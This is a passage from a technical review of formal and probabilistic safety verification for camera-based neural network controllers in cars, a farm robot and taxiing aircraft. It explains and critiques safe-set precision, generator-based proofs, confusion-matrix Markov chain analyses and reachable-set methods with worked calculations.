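Here *z*₀ is the true pair (*d*, *ψ*) and *z* is an estimate of it. The matrix *A*ᵢ and the vector *b*ᵢ come from a linear regression on at least 300 labeled images per cell. They center the ball where LaneNet's estimates usually fall, which corrects for any consistent bias.

The radius *r*ᵢ comes from the safety requirement. In the main version for the car, the tracking error √(*d*² + *ψ*²) must never grow, with *d* in meters and *ψ* in radians. An optimization program finds the estimate closest to the ball's center that would make the error grow in the next step from at least one state in the cell. The radius is slightly smaller than the distance from the ball's center to that estimate. The tracking error is at most 1.23 at the start, so a car whose error never grows stays within 1.23 meters of the lane's center.

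If the car is parallel to the lane and 1.05 meters from its center, correct estimates give a steering angle of 9.6 degrees toward the center. Any inward steering reduces the tracking error, so the heading estimate can be wrong by up to 9.6 degrees without increasing that error. If the car is only 5 centimeters from the center, the correct angle is 0.5 degrees, and a larger heading error can steer the car away from the center. If the car is exactly at the center, any estimation error increases the tracking error.

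The ball is stricter than it needs to be, because it gives an error of one meter the same weight as an error of one radian. For the car at 1.05 meters, the radius is about 0.165, so the ball excludes a distance estimate that is 20 centimeters off, even though the controller would still steer inward until that estimate was wrong by more than a meter. This strictness makes LaneNet look worse than it is, but the proof is still sound.

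Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the balls into the C code of the controller and the motion model, and checked the result with CBMC, a program that analyzes C code. This check accounts for differences between the formulas and their implementation, such as how C calculates an arctangent. Computing the balls for a whole grid took 5 to 23 minutes.

The argument still has a gap, because a shrinking tracking error keeps the offset small but does not keep the heading within 15 degrees, which is only 0.26 radians in the formula. Suppose a car is 1.05 meters from the center and points 14.9 degrees back toward it. The cell's ball, when centered on the true value, allows the heading estimate to be wrong by 8 degrees. With that error, the car may point 15.3 degrees inward a tenth of a second later, even though its tracking error is smaller. Hsieh and colleagues computed no ball for that heading, so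 their check covers only one step from each state in the grid. To cover a whole drive, they would have to add cells for larger headings or require that the car never leave the grid.

### How often LaneNet stayed inside the safe set

Hsieh and colleagues define precision as the share of LaneNet's estimates that fall inside the ball. They measured it for each cell in grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells, on straight roads with two, four or six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. In the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%. With 300 test pictures per cell, the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points lower than the measured one, at 90% confidence.

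The precision was worst near the center of the lane, where it fell to zero in some cells, because the requirement allows almost no error there, as the example at 5 centimeters shows. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a car in the middle of its lane is in little danger. When they tried a more lenient requirement, that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the low precision at the center disappeared.

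Precision remained low in cells where the car is far from the center and points outward. The equations used by Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the car can recover from these states, although they call them truly unsafe. When the car is 1.2 meters from the center and points 15 degrees outward, correct estimates give a steering angle of 26 degrees inward, and the front axle immediately starts to move back. The low precision therefore suggests large errors by LaneNet rather than unrecoverable states.

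Smaller cells improved the precision, partly because one bad state then reduces the radius for fewer neighboring states. Testing only on two-lane roads also improved it, since LaneNet's estimates vary less when the scenes are more similar.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the whole system is safe in the cells where the precision is above 90%, but this conclusion is too strong. The car takes 30 pictures in three seconds, and if each estimate had an independent 90% chance of being inside the ball, all 30 would be inside only 4% of the time. An estimate outside the ball may be harmless, especially with a ball this strict, but the proof does not cover it.

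They also ran the closed loop with the balls in place of LaneNet, choosing a random estimate from the ball at each step. Over 50 three-second runs, the average tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet, so the balls approximate LaneNet fairly well, even in the coarsest grid. But the runs started between 0.6 and 0.9 meters from the center with headings within 3 degrees, so they avoided the regions where precision was worst.

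### The farm robot

The second vehicle is a simulated farm robot that drives at 1 meter per second between rows of plants. Its network, CropFollow, estimates the robot's offset and heading from pictures of corn fields at three stages of growth and tobacco fields at two. The rows are 76 centimeters apart, so the robot hits the plants when it is 38 centimeters from the middle. (The 2021 version put this limit at 22.8 centimeters.) Hsieh and colleagues also want the heading to stay within 30 degrees because the network becomes very inaccurate beyond that.

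The results resemble those for the car, with higher precision in finer grids and poor scores where the robot is near the plants and points toward them. A band of poor scores also runs diagonally through the grid. It comes from the tracking error used for the robot, |*ψ* + arctan(0.1 *d*)|, which is zero when the heading compensates for the offset. In those states, as at the center of the lane, almost any mistake makes the error grow.

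This tracking error is also a poor basis for a safety proof. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the row and points 20 degrees toward the plants. As it moves outward, its heading could fall slowly to 17.8 degrees while the tracking error stays the same. The robot would then be 38 centimeters from the middle and would have hit the plants, despite meeting the requirement at every step. A proof would need a separate limit on the offset. The published definition of the unsafe states is also flawed because it requires both an excessive offset and an excessive heading error, so, read literally, it counts a robot driving straight along inside the corn as safe.

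Both case studies were simulated in Gazebo. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada has been testing this kind of safety guarantee while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

### Verified starts and a bound for the rest

*Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024), a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, uses an image generator, as the taxiing proof did, to link the vehicle's state to the images during verification. Ma combined a lane detector with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Ma also used certified training, which trains a network so that tight bounds can be proved for it, and found that a system of several controllers allows stronger guarantees. The system was tested in the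 driving simulator CARLA, so the thesis verifies safety for a modeled car that sees generated images.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combine a generator with statistics. For the CARLA experiment, they collected 20,000 pictures in several simulated towns, with the car up to 0.8 meters from the lane's center and up to 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) off the lane's direction. They trained a convolutional generator and then a smaller copy, as Katz and colleagues had done for taxiing. The pictures again have 8 by 16 gray pixels, but the generator has ten latent variables instead of two, to account for light, road surface and surroundings.

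They draw 2,000 starting states at random instead of covering the state space with cells. For each state, they use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to help compute where the car could be over the next *K* steps. The state counts as verified if the car cannot get further than *β* from the center of the lane in those steps. A simulation tries just one sequence of pictures, so for a single starting state, this calculation is more informative than a simulation only if it covers the whole range of the latent variables.

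The share of verified starts, *p*, then gives a lower bound for all the others. With the statistical formula that Hsieh and colleagues use for precision, the guarantee would be

P(|*d*ₜ| ≤ *β* for *t* = 0, …, *K*) ≥ *p* − √(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of sampled starts and 1 − *α* the confidence. For 2,000 starts and 99% confidence, the square root is 0.034. If the verifier succeeded for 1,900 of them, or 95%, a new random start would be safe with a probability of at least 91.6%.

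The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because the method proves safety over *K* steps, within the model, for each verified start, but extends the result from the sample to all other starts only statistically. This extension assumes that the vehicle's real starting states follow the same distribution as the sample, so a car that often enters the lane at a sharp angle would need a new sample. The remaining 8.4% in the example includes unsafe starts and starts for which the computed sets were too wide, in unknown proportions.

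The probability also does not account for conditions the generator cannot produce. If no latent value reproduces the glare of a low sun, drawing more starts will not cover that case, and the formula still gives 99% confidence.

### Training the controller to pass

Ma and colleagues also use the verifier during training. They begin with a network that imitates a conventional feedback controller, then add a penalty that grows when the computed sets extend beyond the lane. The penalty must change smoothly with the network's weights, so it approximates the verifier's yes-or-no result.

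To make training more effective, the program also keeps a collection of starts that are difficult to verify and trains on them repeatedly, together with new random ones. It begins with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages, because the computed sets for a long horizon would be far too wide for an untrained controller to learn from.

They compared the resulting controllers with those from three other safe training methods. In CARLA, on a small physical car and in an aircraft simulation, the new controllers had considerably higher guaranteed probabilities of safety and kept to the center of the lane about as well as the others. But a higher guarantee does not necessarily mean the vehicle leaves its lane less often. The training rewards networks whose behavior is easy to bound, so some of the improvement may come from tighter bounds on behavior that was already safe.

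For the aircraft, Ma and colleagues collected another 20,000 pictures in the X-Plane simulator, with offsets up to 10 meters and headings up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees). They call this a landing simulation in the 2026 publication, but in the setup they first described, the aircraft rolls at a constant speed and steers with its nose wheel, which makes it a taxiing task. The publication also includes a simulated drone that has to navigate around obstacles in AirSim, their only test in which the vehicle flies freely. They report formal guarantees and good performance for the drone as well.

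The stated limitations are the low resolution, the lack of color and the small number of latent variables. Each picture has 128 gray values, compared with 393,216 color values for LaneNet. But the verifier analyzes the actual controller at the lower resolution, while the method of Hsieh and colleagues only samples LaneNet's outputs.

### Bounding the network without moving the car

Some work on driving networks does not extend to the closed loop. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train an autoencoder on images from a driving simulator. Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Each training image comes with the control action for that moment, such as a left turn. The method groups the compressed images by action and encloses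 each group in a polytope, a region with flat sides.

Parameshwaran and Wang then attach the decoder *D* to the driving network *F*, so the verifier analyzes *F*(*D*(*z*)) for every point *z* in a polytope. A typical property is that all images in the left-turn region produce a left steering command. To test robustness, they repeat the procedure with brightened, rotated, shifted or blurred images.

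This covers many more images than a small box around one photograph, but like the taxiing generator, it can miss images that a camera would take. The property also requires only that the network agree with the actions in the training data, so a network that turns left too late can pass if the data contain the same late turn.

Parameshwaran and Wang write their properties in temporal logic, but their analysis does not follow the car over time, and they contrast their aim with the closed-loop verification of Katz and colleagues. The compressed numbers in Parameshwaran and Wang's analysis describe an image and do not include the car's offset or heading, so an analyst cannot put the result directly into the equations of motion. The analyst would first have to find out which points *z* can occur at each position on the road.

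*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024), a report from Maynooth University in Ireland, shows how difficult it can be to prove a bound around even one image. The team used a JetBot, a small robot car with a camera, on a track made of Lego road plates. They took 385 pictures and trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the center of the track in a gray image of 112 by 112 pixels. They wanted to prove that the network is locally robust.

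They trained one network in the usual way and another with this property as an additional training goal. In tests, the second network satisfied the property far more often on images altered to mislead it. Proving the property was another matter:

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Unsuitable without modification, because the network returns positions rather than classes |
| ERAN | No conclusion |
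| Reluplex and BaB | Did not support the network's operations |
| nnenum | Stopped with an error |
| NNV | Bounds on the output, but very wide ones |

When each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalized scale, NNV bounded the track center between 9 and 107 pixels horizontally and between 19 and 97 vertically, which covers most of the image. The bounds for the specially trained network were no tighter, at 8 to 107 and 15 to 97. With a change of 0.01, the bounds for both networks covered the entire image.

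Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the verifier's approximations could equally explain them. The second network's better test results suggest that these approximations play a large part. Either way, the bounds are useless for steering, since they allow the track center to be on either side of the robot. The network in the title therefore remained unverified in these experiments, partly because of its design. Bukhari and colleagues found that many tools can't handle its max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block, or its smoothly curved output function.

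### What the physical car tested

| Study | Network output bounded | Loop proved safe in a model | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | No, only sampled | One step at a time, if estimates stay in the balls | Simulated car and farm robot |
| Ma | On generated images | Yes, with a generator | Simulated car |
| Ma and colleagues | On generated images | Over *K* steps for the verified starts | Simulated vehicles and a small physical car |
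| Parameshwaran and Wang | On decoded images | No | Not part of the proof |
| Bukhari and colleagues | Too loosely to be useful | No | Not part of the results |

The physical car is an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car that follows lanes in a miniature city. Ma and colleagues took 400 pictures there, labeled each by hand with the car's offset and heading, and used them to adapt the generator from CARLA. As in the simulated experiments, the guaranteed probability for this car comes from the generator, here the adapted one. The generator has ten latent variables and was adapted with only 400 pictures, so it is hard to know how much of the miniature city it can reproduce.

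The physical runs could have tested the proved property directly, since both concern the distance from the center of the lane. But the published driving score measures something else. At each step, a controller receives

1 − min(1, |*d*ₜ| / *β*)

and the score is the sum over 200 steps. A car that stays exactly in the middle for 199 steps and leaves the lane once scores 199 out of 200. A car that always drives halfway between the center and the limit scores 100, although it never violates the property. Ma and colleagues also describe the 100 runs behind each score as simulated trajectories, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about the physical car.

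A direct test would place the real car at random starting states from the same distribution, let it drive for *K* steps and count the runs in which it leaves the lane. If none of 100 runs failed, the failure rate would be below 3% with 95% confidence. If the car failed more often than the guarantee allows and chance could not explain the excess, the generator or the motion model would have to be wrong.

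## Computing failure probabilities from a table of perception errors

Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet was too complex for the verifier Marabou, but Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed a closed loop that contains it. They replaced the camera and the network with a table that lists, for each true position of the aircraft, how often the network returns each estimate. The analysis does not depend on the size of the network, and it gives a probability of failure instead of a proof of safety.

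The basic idea is slightly older. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates how classification errors change the probability that a whole system meets its requirement. Some errors are much more likely than others to cause a failure, so an overall error rate is not enough for this calculation.

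### From test images to a Markov chain

A table can have only a limited number of rows, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the aircraft's state into classes. The offset has five classes (far left, left, center, right and far right), each 3.2 meters wide. The heading has three (left, straight and right), each about 23 degrees wide. If the offset exceeds 8 meters or the heading exceeds 35 degrees, the aircraft is in an error state and the run ends.

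Using Boeing's 11,108 test images, the researchers counted, for each true class, how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into each of the classes. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it looks like this:

| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
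| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The model uses the percentages, which are the counts divided by their row totals, as probabilities. TaxiNet put 70% of the images in the correct heading class and 62% in the correct offset class. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that it almost never confuses the left side of the centerline with the right. This is true of the offset, with 8 such errors, but the network also classified 211 images of an aircraft pointing right as pointing left.

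The researchers then combined the tables with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the present state alone determines the probability of each next state. At each step, the chain draws an offset estimate and a heading estimate from the tables, the controller chooses an action, and the aircraft moves to another class. PRISM, a program that analyzes such models, calculates the probability of reaching an error state.

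### Two control steps by hand

The controller has three actions and chooses between them as follows:

| Estimated offset | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Center | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

Suppose the aircraft starts in the center and points straight ahead. TaxiNet then estimates the offset as center with a probability of 0.842, left with 0.010 and right with 0.148. Together with the heading probabilities, this gives the chance of each first action:

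straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614

right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121

So the controller turns an aircraft that needs no correction in 39% of cases. A right turn moves the aircraft into the "right" class for both offset and heading, and a second right turn then counts as a heading failure. In that state, the network estimates the offset as center with a probability of 0.339 and left with 0.001, so the chance of a second right turn is

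0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037

The probability of a heading failure after two actions is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two left turns in a row contribute almost nothing to this probability. Nearly all of it comes from the 10.7% entry in the table, which represents images in which the network misclassifies a right heading as a left one.

The aircraft can leave the taxiway after as few as three actions, for example by turning right once and then going straight twice. By then, the chance that it has left is 0.9%, and the chance of a heading failure has risen to 1.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot both probabilities against a horizon *N*, which in their code allows *N* − 1 actions. At *N* = 30, the published transition probabilities give a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 25% chance of a heading failure. Each run ends at its first failure, so the chance of either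 failure is the sum of the two, about 47%. PRISM does such a calculation in less than 0.1 seconds.

The chain draws the offset and heading estimates independently, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a simplification. This matters because some errors cancel out. For example, if the network places a centered aircraft on the right and also estimates that it points left, the controller correctly goes straight. If such errors always occurred together, the chance of going straight at the first step could be as high as 83% with the same error rates, instead of the 61% computed under independence.

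### How much the coarse classes matter

With perfect perception, the modeled aircraft never fails, whichever of the 15 combinations of classes it starts in. Every failure therefore begins with a perception error, but the coarse classes make the consequences much worse.

The model puts aircraft pointing 12 and 34 degrees to the right in the same class, and if either turns right once more, it is counted as exceeding 35 degrees. In the Stanford benchmark, by comparison, a heading estimate of −12 degrees on the centerline produces a steering angle of 5.3 degrees, which turns the aircraft by about 5 degrees in one second. An aircraft pointing 12 degrees to the right would then point 17 degrees to the right, less than half the limit.

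If the model had one more heading class on each side, with the same error rates, a heading failure would require three right turns in a row. The chance of this from the start is about 0.266 × 0.037 × 0.037, or 0.04%.

Small errors near a class boundary are another problem. If the true heading is 11.5 degrees and the network estimates 11.8, the error is only 0.3 degrees, but the table counts it as a wrong class and the controller reacts with a full turn. For both reasons, the 47% is weak evidence of how often Boeing's aircraft would leave a taxiway. The model is more useful for comparing two versions of the same system.

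### Adding a run-time check

Păsăreanu and colleagues made one such comparison using a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. They looked for patterns in the network's neuron values on a separate set of 5,554 images. One resulting rule, which has eight conditions on these values, applied to 755 images, and TaxiNet's estimate was wrong by more than 1 meter or 5 degrees on all of them.

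The check uses the rules that apply to many images. When an image matches one of them, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The researchers computed new confusion matrices from these images and analyzed the chain again:

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct offset class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
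| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Heading failure within 2 actions | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Heading failure within 29 actions | 25% | 13% |
| Off the taxiway within 29 actions | 21% | 14% |

The check improves heading accuracy by only six percentage points, but it cuts the risk of a heading failure by about half because it is good at removing the most dangerous mistake, which is classifying a right heading as left. Among the images that pass, the rate of this mistake is 4.8%, down from 10.7%.

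### Uncertainty in the table

The probabilities in the table come from a limited number of images, only a few hundred for some rows. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a tool called FACT, which converts the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. With a two-hour time limit, FACT could not go beyond *N* = 4. That allows only three actions, the fewest that let the modeled aircraft leave the taxiway.

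Getting even that far required leaving out every mistake that did not occur in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left led to an estimate of "right", but the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. In a test with a shorter horizon, including such mistakes barely changed the interval.

These intervals account only for the size of the sample. The analysis also assumes that the images are independent and that conditions on the taxiway match those in the data.

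### Errors that last

The chain also assumes that perception errors are independent from one step to the next. Under this assumption, if the run-time check has a 17.9% chance of rejecting each picture, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. But the camera would take these ten pictures from almost the same place, so whatever caused the first rejection would probably cause the others. If every picture fails the check in 1% of places, the chance of an abort at a given step is at least 1%, about 300,000 times higher.

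An abort is a safe outcome. Lasting errors that pass the check are more dangerous, and they can change the risk even if the confusion matrix stays the same. A shadow is a realistic cause, since Fremont and colleagues found that shadows made their version of TaxiNet fail.

Suppose 10.7% of the taxiway is in shadow, and TaxiNet always estimates the heading as left there. Its errors elsewhere can be chosen so that the heading table above remains correct. An aircraft that starts in the shadow turns right with probability 0.85, and then turns right again with probability 0.34. Its chance of a heading failure within two actions is therefore 29%. The overall chance is 3.1%, three times the original result.

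The third action is worse. Any aircraft that turned right at the first step and has not yet failed will either turn right again or drive straight off the taxiway. After this action, almost 10% of runs have failed, compared with 2.6% in the original chain.

The effect can reverse over a long run. If each run is either entirely in shadow or entirely outside it, about a quarter of the runs fail within 29 actions, compared with 47% in the original chain. Almost every run in shadow fails, but the other runs have lower error rates than those in the table. The independence assumption can therefore make the computed failure probability too low or too high, depending on how long the causes of errors last.

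*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows the same effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. The car avoided collisions more often as its detection rate rose, but only up to a rate of about 75%. Even with a low detection rate, it could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

*The missing link* (2021) describes the same problem for safety engineers who argue that a car is safe. Hazards arise from sequences of errors, but developers measure a perception network one picture at a time. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position may also misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. The paper proposes a formula that uses the errors in single pictures to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence, with different formulas for different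 conditions if necessary.

One way to model a lasting cause of error is to sample it once per run. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated drone that flies along a wall. The quality of satellite reception stays the same for the whole flight, while the measurement errors change at every step. Eight hours of computing gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 99.81%, at 99.9% confidence. However, the drone's camera-based position estimate is the true position with random errors added, not the output of a real vision system.

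### Separate tables for bright and dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues divide Boeing's images by lighting and build a separate confusion matrix for each group. TaxiNet estimates the heading class correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft is centered and straight in the dark, the network classifies it as pointing left more often (621 images) than it gets both position and heading right (499 images).

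They define a scenario as 20 steps in one type of lighting and calculate the failure probability for two scenarios in a row:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random at each step | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centered and straight, and could otherwise start in any other state. Most of the 3.0% comes from those other starts. For an aircraft certain to start centered and straight, the other published results imply a risk below 1% in bright light.

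The last row uses a single table for all images, as the 2023 study did. Judging from the accuracy figures, about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, about 33% would fail, which is close to the 30.7% from the single table. The single table therefore gives roughly the right average but does not show that almost all failures happen in the dark. An airport that knew this could allow the system to operate only in good light.

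Watson and colleagues also count the offset and heading estimates in pairs, so their model includes mistakes that cancel out. This may help explain why their failure probabilities are lower than the original chain's. Over 40 actions, the original chain gives a failure probability of about 58% for a centered start, while their results for the single table imply at most 29%.

For each scenario, they calculate a vector *b*, which contains the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix *A*, which contains the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

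(*A*₁*A*₂, *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂)

Computing all the taxiing summaries took about 80 seconds, and the researchers could then combine them in any order with little extra work. PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

A further rule covers sequences whose order and length nobody knows in advance. It requires a condition on the aircraft's possible states that still holds after every scenario, as long as the aircraft has not failed. If each scenario then has a failure probability of at most *ε*, the risk over *k* scenarios is at most

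1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues proved this with *ε* = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark scenarios. That bound reaches 84% after five scenarios, so it has little practical use. They proved it with *ε* = 0.01 for bright scenarios only, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten scenarios.

Using a separate table for each scenario requires knowing which conditions matter and having enough images of each. Errors within a scenario are still modeled as independent from step to step, so a patch of shadow on a bright day would need its own table.

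### Allowing for differences within a class

All states within a class share a row in the confusion matrix, although the network may misjudge some of them much more often than others. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize the taxiing study for ignoring these differences. They replace each probability with a range wide enough to cover every state in the class.

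Their example is a car that has to brake for an obstacle. In one test, the chance of detecting the obstacle depends on the distance *x* in meters:

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.1(*x* − 35)))

This gives 62% at 30 meters and 50% at 35 meters. Suppose a class covers all distances between the two, and the car detects the obstacle in 560 of 1,000 pictures. A 95% confidence interval for the average detection rate is 53% to 59%, which does not include the rate at either end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore estimate how much the rate changes within the class, here 12 percentage points, and widen the interval by that amount on each side, to 41% to 71%. PRISM then finds the lowest and highest probability of safety that values within these ranges allow.

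Small classes contain fewer pictures, so their confidence intervals are wider, but large classes need a larger margin for differences within them.

Another test of the method used a real object detector, YOLO11, in CARLA. The car started 50 meters from the obstacle at 20 meters per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The computed ranges included the measured probability of safety for every class size. Without the margin for differences within a class, the ranges included it only for small classes. Models with a single detection rate per class never included the measured value.

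The guarantee has two weak points. It assumes that the true detection rate changes within a class by no more than the fitted curve does. The confidence intervals also treat every picture as independent, but the 181,000 pictures come from only 500 drives. A 5-meter class contains about nine pictures from each drive, all taken within a second. If these nine pictures always gave the same result, the correct intervals would be almost three times as wide.

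*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a perception system that returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The controller may take only actions that a safety filter permits for that set. The probability table then lists how often each set occurs for each true state. The table can become very large, since the 15 states of the taxiing model could form 32,768 different sets.

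### Checking the table in a new environment

A table from one airport may be wrong at another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether results from one environment hold in a new one. They compute ranges for the error probabilities from data in the first environment and use them to find a lower limit on the probability of safety. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each class, how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie within the old ranges, which they call the conformance confidence.

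The researchers' first test system has no camera. A simulated vehicle has to reach a target whose position it estimates with random errors. From the usual starting point, the guaranteed success rate was 69%. In new data from the same environment, the conformance confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. When the researchers shifted the position estimates by 2.45 units or more, the confidence fell to zero in all ten cases, and the vehicle's actual success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly tell whether the original guarantee still applied.

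The test's overall score is the median across all classes, so it can remain high even if perception has become much worse in almost half of them. A guarantee for the whole system requires the ranges to be correct in every class. If the ranges in each of the 576 classes had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be practically zero. Peper and colleagues considered using the lowest score instead, but it is often very low simply because a class contains little data.

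The size of the classes also strongly affected the guaranteed success rate here. For the same vehicle with the same errors, the rate was 3.6% with squares 1 unit wide, 69.5% with a width of 0.75, and 99.98% with a width of 0.5.

The second test is the MountainCar exercise, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed success rate of 99.9% for two starting states. In one of them, the car is about four steps from the goal and already moving toward it at top speed. They name model size as the main limitation, because vehicles with complicated motion need either very many classes or very cautious bounds.

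## Computing reachable sets and how far the methods scale

Verification that uses a table of perception errors does not analyze the network. A proof that includes the network has to carry a set of states through it at every step, and the computed set can grow too large to prove anything, even if the real vehicle is well controlled.

### Why computed sets grow

Take a system with one state variable *x* and a controller that always corrects half of the error:

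*x*′ = *x* + *u*, with *u* = −0.5 *x*

Suppose *x* starts between −1 and 1. A verifier that analyzes only the controller finds that *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because it includes the case where *x* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, but the controller returns −0.5 when *x* is 1. Substituting the controller's formula, *u* = −0.5*x*, into *x*′ = *x* + *u* before computing the range gives *x*′ = 0.5*x*, so the next state actually lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

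Repeating the separate calculation gives ±2.25 after the second step and ±3.375 after the third, while the composed calculation gives ±0.25 and ±0.125. After three steps, the range from the separate calculation is 27 times as wide as the composed one, and it keeps growing even though the real system settles at zero.

Cai and colleagues use the term "one-step error" for the excess that arises within one control period. The original taxiing proof has this error because it treats the headings and steering angles in a cell as independent.

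Over multiple steps, error comes from rounding each step's result out to whole cells. If the example has one cell from −1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, the correct range of ±0.5 overlaps both, so the next step starts from ±1 again and the computed set never shrinks.

### Composition, star sets and unrolling

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues join the equations of motion to the image generator and the controller, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. They first added the equations as a last layer of the network and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN. This failed for taxiing because the verifier's initial, rough bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, the angle at which the tangent in the equations is infinite.

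Their second version uses star sets. A star set describes a region by a center *c*, a few direction vectors *v*ᵢ and linear conditions on the coefficients *α*ᵢ:

{*c* + *α*₁*v*₁ + … + *α*ₖ*v*ₖ : *Aα* ≤ *b*}

In the example above, the pair (*x*, *u*) is *α*(1, −0.5) with *α* between −1 and 1. The sum of the two coordinates is 0.5*α*, which gives the correct range because both coordinates share the same coefficient. A linear layer changes only the center and the vectors. At a ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative, the program splits the star in two, so the number of stars can grow quickly. The program approximates the sine and tangent in the taxiing equations, each with a straight line plus a bound on its error.

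Unrolling reduces multi-step error by chaining two or more control periods into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. The program also has to compute the sets for the steps in between, since the aircraft could leave the runway during one of them.

| Method for taxiing | Cells after two steps from one cell | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 55 | 661 | Not stated |
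| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's. This difference matters when the margin is small. On the grid with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. In another test with a less thoroughly trained controller, both new methods succeeded and the original one failed. But unrolling the second step multiplied the computing time by 77.

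### The emergency braking benchmark

In the braking benchmark of Cai and colleagues, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its state consists of the distance *d* and the speed *v*. Akinwande and colleagues give the motion as

*d*′ = *d* − 0.05 *v*

*v*′ = *v* − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 *u*)

for each step of 0.05 seconds, with constants they read from the released model. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command *u* between 0 and 1. The starting states cover distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second, in 10,000 cells of 0.6 meters by 0.3 meters per second.

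These networks are too large for exact star-set analysis, and some of their units are not ReLUs. Since the car's motion is linear here, Cai and colleagues could add it to the network as a last layer and use α,β-CROWN. For each cell, they first simulated runs to see which cells the car reaches, then widened that range until the verifier could prove that it contains every successor.

Computing reachable sets one step at a time did not prove any cell safe, even for a car 60 meters away that is barely moving. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimeters per step, but if it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, that is enough to enter the next cell. The method then treats every distance and speed in the new cell as reachable, including its near edge and top speed, and repeats this cell by cell until the reachable set includes the obstacle.

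The car has to lose 0.3 meters per second between roundings to break this chain. In one step, that takes a deceleration of 6 m/s², or fairly hard braking. In three steps, the modeled car loses 0.38 meters per second without braking at all. Unrolling therefore helps a great deal, and so does a slower controller:

| Commands per second | Cells proved safe, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
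| 20 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| 10 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
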